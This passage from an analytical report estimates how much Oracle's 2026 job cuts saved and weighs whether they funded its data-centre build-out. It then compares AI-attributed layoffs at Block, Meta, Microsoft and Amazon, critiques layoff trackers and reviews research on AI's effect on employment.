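| Sales and marketing | $8.33 billion | 28,000 | $298,000 | 6,000 | $1.79 billion |
| Services | $4.56 billion | 35,500 | $128,000 | 3,000 | $0.39 billion |
| General and administrative | $1.62 billion | 11,500 | $141,000 | 1,000 | $0.14 billion |
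| Cloud and software operations, hardware | not used | not used | $227,000 (assumed) | 4,000 | $0.91 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **21,000** | **$4.8 billion** |

The expense of running the cloud can't be used to estimate pay, because it includes the data centres' electricity, rent and depreciation. Dividing it by the number of employees would give more than $600,000 each. This estimate therefore assumes that cutting each of the last 4,000 jobs saved the same amount as the average for the other 17,000.

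The $4.8 billion is probably too high, partly because the expenses include much besides pay. Research expense includes computer equipment, for example, and sales expense includes commissions that Oracle paid in earlier years, which it spreads over about four years and can't recover by dismissing salespeople now. Most of the layoffs also came near the end of the year, so the midpoint understates how many people Oracle employed during the year and overstates the expense per employee.

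The estimate also includes share-based pay, which isn't paid in cash. Leaving out the share-based pay that Oracle reports for research and administration lowers the estimate to about $4.2 billion.

The location of the cuts could offset some of the overstatement, but probably not all of it. The United States had 36% of Oracle's employees in May 2025 but 43% of the job losses, and American staff are likely to cost more than the average.

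Oracle's latest results suggest a smaller saving than the table does. Research expense in the quarter to August 2026 was $90 million lower than a year earlier, or $360 million at an annual rate, compared with the $1.55 billion the table implies. This understates the saving somewhat, because research expense would probably have risen without the cuts. If it had grown by 4%, as it did in fiscal 2026, the saving would be about $190 million a quarter, or $760 million a year, which is about half of what the table implies. If the same ratio held for the other functions, the cuts would save about $2.4 billion a year in total.

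So $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion seems a reasonable range. The lower figure is based on one function in one quarter, and the cost of AI tools may be hiding some of the savings on pay.

Even the top of that range is only about half of TD Cowen's estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion. The bank's figures work out to $400,000 per job if 20,000 cuts save $8 billion, and $333,000 if 30,000 cuts save $10 billion. Both are well above the expense per employee in any row of the table. At the table's average, 20,000 to 30,000 cuts would save $4.5 billion to $6.8 billion. TD Cowen's estimate looks too high unless it includes other savings, such as offices and contractors.

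### The objection that the savings are too small

Data centres cost so much that even large layoffs pay for little of them. The upper estimate of $4.8 billion equals about 20% of the $23.7 billion shortfall in fiscal 2026. Oracle expects to spend $70 billion in fiscal 2027, after customers' contributions. The upper estimate is about 7% of that amount, and the lower estimate is about 3%.

Comparing the savings with the fiscal 2026 gap also makes the funding argument look stronger than it is. Most of the people dismissed in the main round were on the payroll for ten months of that year, and severance used up some of the early savings, so Oracle could not have closed a fifth of the gap by cutting jobs in March. S&P's forecast of a $42 billion shortfall in fiscal 2027 is a better comparison, because the savings would last the whole year. The upper estimate of the savings is about 11% of that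 shortfall.

Oracle was paying for the data centres mostly with borrowed money, so it is more relevant to compare the savings from the layoffs with the cost of borrowing than with the full price of the data centres. The savings fell far short of that price, but the funding argument doesn't require them to cover it.

A job cut saves money every year, as long as Oracle doesn't refill the job, so the savings could go towards the yearly interest on its debt. The lower estimate of $2.4 billion would pay a year's interest on the $43 billion of notes that Oracle issued in fiscal 2026. At the 6.5% yield on its ten-year bonds, $4.8 billion a year would pay the interest on another $74 billion, slightly more than its planned net capital expenditure for fiscal 2027. The savings could therefore make a large part of the debt affordable, but they are too small to buy the data centres, and Oracle would still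 have to repay or refinance what it borrowed.

The savings may also affect Oracle's credit rating. S&P compares a company's debt with its EBITDA, its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. An analysis carried by Euronext reported that S&P put Oracle's ratio at 3.6 in May 2026 and expected it to peak at 4.4 in the next two fiscal years. S&P could lower the rating again, to junk, if the ratio stayed above 4.5.

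With so little room, a few billion dollars matter. Suppose Oracle earns $50 billion on this measure in the year the ratio reaches 4.4, which means S&P counts its debt as $220 billion. If those earnings include $2.4 billion to $4.2 billion of savings from job cuts, the ratio without the savings would be 4.6 to 4.8, which is over the limit. The $50 billion is an illustration, and S&P may not have counted all the savings in its forecast. But in a case like this, savings worth 3% to 7% of capital expenditure could decide whether Oracle keeps an investment-grade rating.

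Profit targets also link the job cuts to the data centres. Borrowing lets Oracle build a data centre without using its own cash, but depreciation still reduces its profits for years. Depreciation rose from $3.9 billion to $7.6 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase well within the range of what the job cuts may save in a year.

In September, Oracle forecast adjusted earnings of $8.10 a share for fiscal 2027, up $1.27 from the fiscal 2026 figure of $6.83, which excludes one-off investment gains. After tax at 20%, savings of $2.4 billion would be worth about 64 cents a share, based on roughly 3 billion shares. That is about half of the expected increase, although some of the savings had begun in fiscal 2026. Oracle had already credited efficiency measures with part of its profit growth in the spring.

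It is harder to show that the layoffs reassured lenders or shareholders. S&P lowered Oracle's rating less than four months after the March emails, and when it improved its forecast of the company's debt ratio, it credited the preferred stock. The shares fell sharply in June even though investors already knew about the job cuts. The reaction might have been worse without the cuts, but if they were meant to impress either group, they did not work very well.

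The objection therefore rules out only the crudest version of the funding argument, in which the saved salaries paid directly for data centres. Oracle was close to its borrowing limits, so savings of this size were worth having. That gave it a strong motive to cut jobs, though the savings would also appeal to managers who had noticed that AI let them do without some of their staff.

### Oracle's other ways of paying

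Oracle has repeatedly said it needs less money than people assume. Responding in December 2025 to analysts who expected Oracle to raise more than $100 billion for the data centres, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company would need less, and possibly "substantially less", Fortune reported.

So far Magouyrk has been right. In February, Oracle raised $30 billion from bonds and preferred stock within days of announcing its plan, and said investors had asked for substantially more than it was selling. It has since sold $20 billion of common stock and expects to raise up to $20 billion more.

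Part of the difference comes from Oracle's customers, who under some large AI contracts pay for the processors in advance or supply their own. In June, Oracle put the value of this hardware at $75 billion and said the arrangement greatly reduced the capital it had to raise.

This is good evidence that Oracle can build more than its own finances would allow, but weaker evidence that cash was not a problem. The forecast of $70 billion for fiscal 2027 already excludes what customers are due to contribute that year, so we should not subtract the $75 billion from it again. Fiscal 2026 cash flow also includes $4.6 billion of customer prepayments, without which the shortfall would have been more than $28 billion.

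Oracle also ended fiscal 2026 with $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an unused $10 billion credit line. With that much money, it did not have to dismiss anyone to pay its bills in the spring. Oracle wrote in its 10-K that it had enough for at least the next twelve months.

But most of that cash was borrowed. Without the $42.7 billion it raised, after costs, by selling new notes, Oracle would have run out of money before the end of the year. The $31.9 billion is also less than the shortfall S&P expected in fiscal 2027 alone. The cash shows that Oracle could still borrow, but it doesn't rule out a need to save.

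The dividend is better evidence that Oracle was not desperately short of cash. Oracle paid $5.7 billion to its common shareholders in fiscal 2026, more than the upper estimate of what the job cuts save in a year. It could have suspended the dividend and kept the staff, but it continued to pay 50 cents a share each quarter. However, it was also preparing to sell $20 billion of new stock, and companies that stop their dividends usually see their share price fall. Managers may well have thought that investors would react worse to a suspended dividend than to layoffs.

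Oracle could also have built data centres more slowly. It says in its 10-K that it can adjust the timing of some discretionary capital expenditure. But it had signed contracts to deliver most of the capacity, and delays would have postponed the revenue it needed to pay its debts.

Oracle had other ways to raise money and used several of them, so it is unlikely that a lack of cash forced it to cut 21,000 jobs. Managers could still have preferred cutting jobs to selling more shares or borrowing more at 6.5%. If they did, the layoffs would still count as cuts made to fund data centres.

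### Results since the layoffs

Oracle's spending rose again in the quarter to 31 August 2026. Capital expenditure was $28.45 billion, more than half of the total for fiscal 2026, according to Constellation Research. After customer prepayments, Oracle itself spent $17.97 billion, or about $72 billion at an annual rate, which is close to its forecast. Before prepayments are deducted, $4.8 billion would cover about 15 days of capital expenditure at the quarter's rate.

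Cash from operations reached a record $23 billion, so free cash flow was negative by only about $5.4 billion. Customers' prepayments made up much of the improvement. Gross capital expenditure exceeded net capital expenditure by about $10.5 billion. If the $23 billion includes all of that $10.5 billion, as operating cash flow included similar prepayments in fiscal 2026, the rest of the business brought in about $12.5 billion.

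During the same quarter, Oracle finished selling the $20 billion of common stock. It reported all this on 10 September and began another round of layoffs four days later. A sudden cash shortage is a poor explanation for the new round, because Oracle had just received so much cash. A lasting effort to hold down costs while spending stays high fits better, as do reasons that have little to do with funding.

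In October, Oracle told investors it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional money through fiscal 2030, half by selling shares and half by borrowing (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). Refinancing old debt doesn't count toward the limit. Oracle also forecast free cash flow of at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Its shares rose by as much as 14% that day (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*) and closed 10.7% higher.

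Their reaction suggests that investors cared a lot about how much more money Oracle would ask them for. The limit also makes savings on staff more valuable. Over fiscal 2027 and 2028, the job cuts might save between $4.8 billion and $9.6 billion, equal to a quarter to a half of the new money Oracle has allowed itself to raise. In fiscal 2029, they could provide 8% to 16% of the promised $30 billion. Most of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere. Alongside wider profit margins, Ehsan lists lower capital expenditure and turning signed contracts into cash.

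Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027 (Dunya News, *Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2028*, 2026). If Oracle cut jobs mainly because it needed cash, it should have less reason to cut more after that, and it may rehire in teams that lost people they needed. If it kept cutting jobs once it had plenty of cash, those cuts would be harder to attribute to spending on data centres.

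## AI-attributed job cuts across the technology sector in 2026

Other technology companies had much the same AI tools as Oracle in 2026, and several were also spending heavily on data centres. But they gave very different reasons for their job cuts, and the published totals of AI layoffs combine those reasons, so they don't show a common pattern that would help to explain Oracle's cuts.

### Four other companies

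| Company | Cuts | Share of staff | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | More than 4,000 (February 2026) | About 40% | AI tools let a smaller team do more |
| Meta | About 8,000 (May 2026) | About 10% | Efficiency, and offsetting other investments |
| Microsoft | Buyout offers (April 2026) | Open to about 7% of US staff | A choice for long-serving employees |
| Amazon | 14,000 (October 2025) and 16,000 (January 2026) | About 9% of office staff | Fewer layers of management |

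Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made the boldest claim that AI can replace workers, and a much clearer one than Oracle makes in its filings. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published on 26 February 2026, co-founder Jack Dorsey wrote that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools "can do more and do it better". But he also wrote that the tools were improving every week and that he would rather act early than react later, so some of the cuts were probably made in anticipation of what the tools would be able to do.

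Estrada (2026) interviewed Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, for *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Staff had been using goose, an AI agent that Block built, for about 18 months. Ahuja reported a 40% gain in developer productivity since September, and said that a risk model that would once have taken a quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time. She also said that managers had planned the job cuts from the bottom up, without a company-wide target for the number.

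A 40% gain in output per engineer is large, but it doesn't justify cuts of this size. With that gain, Block could produce the same output with 1/1.4, or about 71%, as many engineers, so it could cut about 29% of them. Block cut about 40% of its whole workforce, including many people who don't write code, and it still planned to grow.

Ahuja responded to people who blamed overhiring by pointing to gross profit per employee. It stayed near $500,000 while Block grew from a few thousand people to around 13,000, then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. She expected about $2 million in 2026, but that figure proves little, because dismissing 40% of the staff raises the ratio whatever the reason. With 10,000 employees and the gross profit Block forecast, the ratio would have been about $1.2 million.

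The rise in 2025 is more interesting because it came before the cuts. But Block's financial products, mainly consumer loans, produced about two-thirds of the growth in its gross profit between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, and a company can lend more without its programmers working faster.

The argument that overhiring led to Block's job cuts rests on the company's earlier growth. Block had 3,835 employees in December 2019 and nearly 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to AI Productivity's *Block Cuts 4,000 Jobs and Credits AI*. The same article quotes Block's former head of communications, who thought the cuts looked like "standard prioritization and cost management". The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* also attributes the cuts to overhiring and structural problems that predate the AI tools.

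Dorsey conceded that Block had overhired during the pandemic, partly by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024. Block had already shed more than 2,000 people since its peak, and each remaining employee brought in about twice as much gross profit as in 2019, so overhiring could explain some of the last 4,000 cuts, but probably not all of them.

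Some employees doubted that AI tools could do their work. AInauten's *Current and former Block workers say AI can’t do their jobs* describes a man in the product department who wondered, months before the layoffs, whether he was training his own replacement. He told a colleague that the technology was nowhere near good enough yet. Former Oracle employees gave similar accounts and have the same bias.

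Block has since beaten its first-quarter forecasts and raised its expected growth in gross profit for the year from 18% to 19% (Block, 2026). Most of that quarter came before the cuts, so the results are an early and weak test of the AI tools. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would have to take on more work in the near term, which could keep output up for a while even if the tools fell short.

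Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) found that Block had rehired only about four people in the first weeks after its layoffs. One of them said managers had called the layoff a clerical error, which suggests that Block chose whom to dismiss too hastily more than that the AI tools failed. Ahuja expected to hire salespeople and AI engineers, so new hires would not show that Block was refilling the old jobs.

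Meta, by contrast, cited the need to fund its push into AI when it began notifying roughly 8,000 employees of job cuts in May (Quartz, 2026). Janelle Gale, its head of personnel, had told staff in April that the cuts would make the company more efficient and help offset its other investments. Meta therefore said openly that it was cutting jobs partly to make room for other spending, a motive that analysts only inferred in Oracle's case.

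Meta's savings were small compared with its capital expenditure. If each job cost Meta $400,000 a year, 8,000 cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, less than 3% of the at least $115 billion in capital expenditure it planned for 2026 at the start of the year. That share is at or below the bottom of the range for Oracle. Meta was also under less financial pressure than Oracle, with more than $40 billion of free cash flow in 2025. A company can therefore cut jobs to help fund investment even when the savings cover very little of it and the company is not short of cash.

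Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also said in January that one very talented person could now finish projects that used to need big teams. That was a claim about substitution, but Meta did not give substitution as the main reason for the May layoffs. Meta's smaller cuts in January fell on its virtual-reality division as the company moved money towards AI devices, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026). A total for Meta's "AI layoffs" therefore combines a shift between products with a funding cut, and possibly some substitution.

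Microsoft made no comparable claim about AI when it offered buyouts in April. It presented them as a choice for long-serving employees, who qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70. AI may still have influenced the decision to shrink the workforce, and Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres. But the rule applies regardless of the work people do, so it would be a poor way to remove the jobs that AI can do best. It suits a company that wants to lower its payroll without choosing whom to dismiss, since long-serving staff tend to be well paid.

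In 2025, Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs through ordinary layoffs. It also said that year that AI was writing 20% to 30% of the code in some of its projects, which led many people to link the layoffs to AI. The coding figure shows that Microsoft was using the tools, but not how many programmers it could do without.

Amazon's explanations have changed the most. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to reduce the number of office employees over the next few years. When Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs that October, its head of personnel, Beth Galetti, described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet and said the company needed to be leaner. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really financially driven and not even really AI-driven, "not right now at least". He blamed the layers of management Amazon added as it grew.

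In January 2026 Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs, again citing a need to reduce layers and bureaucracy. Galetti wrote that the company did not plan to make broad cuts every few months. Amazon offered little evidence for any of these explanations. Its free cash flow had fallen to about $11 billion in 2025, and in February it forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026, which gives some reason to think that money mattered. In June, a news report carried by MyJoyOnline (2026) still grouped Amazon with the companies cutting thousands of jobs while investing in AI, although Amazon's chief executive had denied that AI was the main cause.

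Among smaller companies, the software maker Atlassian most directly linked job cuts to funding AI. It said in March that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI", The Irish Times reported. Atlassian is not building data centres on Oracle's scale, so its investment could be very different from Oracle's, such as hiring AI engineers or paying for access to other companies' models.

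### How the running totals are made

Most articles about technology layoffs cite one or both of two counts. One comes from Layoffs.fyi, a website that the entrepreneur Roger Lee started in 2020, which tracks cuts at technology companies using press reports, company statements and tips. By late June 2026 it had counted more than 119,800 laid-off employees at 196 companies, according to Human Resources Director's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs as AI reshapes tech workforce* (2026). That figure includes reported layoffs from any cause, not only those attributed to AI.

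A few large companies can also account for much of the Layoffs.fyi total. Press estimates of Oracle's March layoffs ranged from 10,000 to 30,000, which would be about 8% to 25% of that total.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts across all US industries and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. CME Group (2026) advises caution with these figures because they do not separate imminent layoffs from later ones. Blumenfeld noted, for example, that Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Most of those workers may keep their jobs for years, and some positions could be cut only when the people in them retire.

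The 2026 figures below come from the firm's monthly reports. The January and February figures are partly calculated from percentages, and the figure for each group of months is the difference between two running totals.

| Month | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | Share citing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
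| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **Year to November** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

The November figures for AI come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's summary of the report. The year's total for AI is 2.6 times the 54,694 job cuts that employers had attributed to it by the same point in 2025. Cuts for all reasons fell by 41% over the same period, though 2025 was unusual because the US government was dismissing many of its employees.

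The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too much from month to month for changes in the technology to explain. It fell from nearly 39,000 in May to about 1,300 in October, then rose 16-fold in November. The swings reflect when a few large employers announced cuts and what reasons they gave. Block alone could account for more than 4,000 of the roughly 4,700 cuts attributed to AI in February.

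The mix of employers citing AI has also changed. In November, consumer-goods makers and insurers were citing it, as were technology companies, Andy Challenger told reporters, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason that month, although they lead all industries for the year with 178,450.

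*Challenger Report May 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists each job cut under only one reason, and its 24 categories add up exactly to the total. The categories include "Artificial Intelligence", "Cost-Cutting" and "Restructuring". A company that restructures to save money for AI spending fits all three, but each of its cuts can count under only one. The AI category also seems broad. In April, Challenger said that technology companies were often citing AI spending as well as innovation, so the category may include jobs cut to fund AI spending, where AI took over none of the work.

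Amazon and Microsoft show how much the choice of category matters. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January were more than twice the number in that month's AI category, so the firm tracking the cuts must have put most or all of them elsewhere. Microsoft's offer probably went under buyouts, which jumped to 9,295 in April from 361 in the whole first quarter. Microsoft had about 125,000 US employees in mid-2025, so the 7% eligible for the offer would be about 8,750 people, close to April's buyout total. If the match is not a coincidence, the tracking firm counted everyone eligible before anyone knew how many would accept.

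### How Challenger classed Oracle

Challenger, Gray & Christmas has not said in these reports which category it used for Oracle. The firm noted in its March report that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs but had given no total. Technology cuts that month came mainly from the computer maker Dell, and the firm took Dell's figure from its annual filing. If it treated Oracle the same way, it would have counted the 21,000 cuts in June, when Oracle published its 10-K.

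The AI category probably didn't include all 21,000 of Oracle's cuts. It had 24,999 cuts in June and July together, which would leave only about 4,000 for every other employer in both months. The Irish Times reported that AI was the most common reason in July, and it could hardly have led with fewer than 4,000 cuts. The firm may have split Oracle's total, given it another reason, or counted only the layoffs that Oracle reported to US states. Oracle's September round probably added little to the AI category, since the company gave no number and the whole category was small that autumn.

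The press has been less careful. The Irish Times article, which first appeared in the Financial Times, lists Oracle among the employers that attributed mass layoffs to AI. It says Oracle cut 21,000 jobs because of increased investment in AI, then quotes a former Oracle strategist who believed staff were training the system that would replace them. A reader could easily confuse the claim about spending with the claim about replacement.

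### Layoffs or slower hiring?

Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records for millions of US workers and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or rose.

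The 13% figure comes from comparing people within the same company at the same time. If a company cut jobs everywhere because its sales fell, the cuts would affect exposed and less exposed occupations alike and would not produce the gap. The result also held when the three economists left out technology companies, so overhiring in that industry can't fully explain it.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* raises a serious objection about timing. It used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Something else, such as higher interest rates, must have started the decline. AI could still have prolonged it, and the payroll study is stronger evidence on that point because the gap kept widening as the tools spread.

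Companies can shrink their workforce by hiring fewer people, without layoffs. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini studied the employment histories of about 62 million people at 285,000 US companies. They counted a company as having adopted AI if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into the business. Within six quarters, junior employment at those companies fell by about 8% relative to other companies, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, and departures did not rise. Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reached a similar conclusion in 2026 from a government survey of households. Young people were finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but those who already had such jobs were not losing them much more often.

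*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the number of layoffs could stay at zero while AI reduces employment. In the simulation, 300 people and a number of AI systems compete for jobs at 25 companies. A company dismisses a person only if replacing them with AI would save more in wages over 12 periods than the dismissal costs, which is two periods' wages. When AI costs 70% of a wage, the saving is 12 × 0.3, or 3.6 periods' wages, so companies dismiss people. When AI costs 90% of a wage, the saving is only 1.2 periods' wages, and no company dismisses anyone. Yet fewer people have jobs in the second case, because AI still fills many of the vacancies and companies expand less. The simulation's numbers are invented, so they do not measure the size of the effect in real companies.

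Other studies have found that AI has had little effect on jobs or pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but the study ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2026 that layoffs in the US information sector, which includes technology companies, had been rising since December 2025. It could not link the rise to AI, and it found little difference between exposed and other occupations in wages, job growth or hiring, according to The Irish Times.

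These results are partly compatible, because a large effect on workers under 26 in a few occupations can disappear in an average over all workers. Denmark also differs from the United States, and the Danish data end in 2024. Most of this research covers a period before the coding agents of late 2025 and 2026, so it may understate what companies could do with AI by the time of Oracle's main layoffs.

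### Actual and expected gains

Surveys of executives suggest that many companies have cut jobs before AI made those jobs unnecessary. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 60% of executives reported reducing staff in anticipation of AI, including 21% who reported large reductions. Only 2% reported large reductions because of AI's actual use.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found few AI layoffs when it surveyed businesses in its region in August 2025. About 40% of service companies used AI, but only 1% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, and 13% expected to in the next six. Most of those companies were much smaller than Oracle and did not employ thousands of programmers.

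*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI. More than 80% reported that AI had no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

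Oracle's headcount fell by 13% in one year. If AI tools were the main reason, the drop would be far larger than most executives expect AI to cause even over three years. That is possible for a company with so many programmers and such early access to AI, but evidence about typical companies gives little support to the claim that AI was the main reason.

Executives may not notice small gains, but company accounts can reveal them. Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta, Rozalia Pal and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, combined a survey of more than 12,000 European companies with their financial records. Companies that adopt AI tend to be more productive already, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. The study therefore used adoption rates at similar American companies to predict which European ones would adopt AI. It found that AI raised output per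 worker by about 4% and did not reduce employment in the short run.

A 4% gain is far below what some technology companies would need to keep output the same after their cuts. Block's remaining employees, for example, would each have to produce about two-thirds more. Block or Oracle could exceed 4%, since the average company in the European study was not using AI agents to write most of its software. But companies that claim much larger gains need better evidence than a general reference to AI.

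The Irish Times cites a 2026 paper in which the companies that used AI most intensively employed 10% more new workers than before they adopted it. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, since growing companies may have more money to spend on AI, but it does count against the idea that heavy AI use must lead to layoffs.

### Altman's remark and the case against it

Sam Altman accused some companies of AI washing in an interview at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, a week before Block announced its layoffs. JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026) quotes him as saying that they were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", but that there was also "some real displacement by AI". Many headlines reported only one of these points. Altman said that he did not know the percentages, and expected the effect on jobs to become noticeable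 within a few years.

Altman's remark plays down what AI can do, which goes against OpenAI's interest in selling AI but serves its interest in avoiding blame for unemployment. The remark is a reasonable warning about individual companies but poor evidence of how common AI washing is.

Other critics have less of this conflict of interest. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating a lot of work, and thought many announcements were meant to impress investors. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, did not find the big layoff announcements credible either, though she believed AI was letting companies hire less. The research firm Oxford Economics argued in January that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI were replacing large numbers of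 workers, and it was not.

Block is these critics' best example. Its shares rose almost 20% after it announced the layoffs, and within days Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported on the suspicions. But Block published strong results and a higher profit forecast at the same time, so the layoffs may not explain all of the rise.

Fewer than half of the job-cut announcements in a Financial Times analysis of the past year led to a higher share price the next day. Companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over the next 30 trading days. Many were software companies whose shares had already been falling, so citing AI may not have caused the poor performance. Still, a chief executive who had followed these results would have had little reason to falsely cite AI to raise the share price.

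Pandemic overhiring is also a less convincing alternative explanation for job cuts in 2026 than it was three years earlier. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together cut nearly 60,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, largely to reverse their pandemic hiring, though they could have overhired again since then or cut too few jobs the first time.

The strongest argument against widespread AI washing is that companies that fear a public outcry have an incentive to leave AI out of their explanations for job cuts. Employers' statements could therefore overstate AI's role at companies such as Block and understate it at others, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

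### Rules on stating AI's role

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers filing mass-layoff notices whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs. Employers that tick the box for this must name the technology. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon, had filed notices since the change and none had ticked the box.

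This is evidence against the view that AI layoffs were already common in 2025, but it is not decisive. Employers judge their own reasons, the form covers only jobs in New York, and companies may have avoided ticking the box because the notices are public. A company that cut jobs to pay for data centres could also truthfully leave the box blank, because the work had not been automated.

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a national reporting rule, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would also have to report people they hired and vacancies they left unfilled because of AI, as well as employees they retrained. Reporting unfilled vacancies would be particularly useful, given the evidence that AI reduces hiring more than it increases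 layoffs.

The bill would require companies to report how many layoffs AI had caused, and auditors, employees and journalists could compare that number with a company's other statements. It would not settle arguments about motives, because companies would still have to decide which layoffs to attribute to AI, including those where a budget target and an AI tool affected the same job.

European Union law already requires an employer planning collective redundancies to give workers' representatives the reasons in writing and send a copy to the public authorities. The law doesn't specifically require employers to address AI, and the documents are often not public. Any such documents from Oracle, which has staff in Romania and other member states, could still contain a more specific explanation than the one it gave to investors.

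### Applying this to one company

An average for the sector can't show why one company cut jobs. If AI had taken over the work in 20% of all technology job cuts, it could account for a fifth of the cuts at every company, or for all of the cuts at some companies and none at others. Oracle's share could be anywhere from zero to 100% with the same sector average.

The comparison still helps in judging which explanations are plausible. Meta cut jobs to offset its AI spending and said so, even though the savings were a tiny part of that spending. Block made much deeper cuts than Oracle without having data centres to pay for. So neither an expensive building programme nor a shortage of cash is necessary for a large layoff that managers attribute to AI.

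None of the four companies is a good control for Oracle, however. A good control would have the same tools, products and staff but no need to finance data centres. Block comes closest to having no such need, but it is a payments company with a different hiring history. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were also building data centres and had far more cash from other businesses than Oracle did.

If AI mainly reduces hiring rather than causing layoffs, part of its effect at Oracle would appear in the net fall of 21,000 jobs but not in severance costs or layoff notices. Identifying that effect would require Oracle's hiring records by occupation, ideally with the age or seniority of the people hired before and after its teams began using AI tools.
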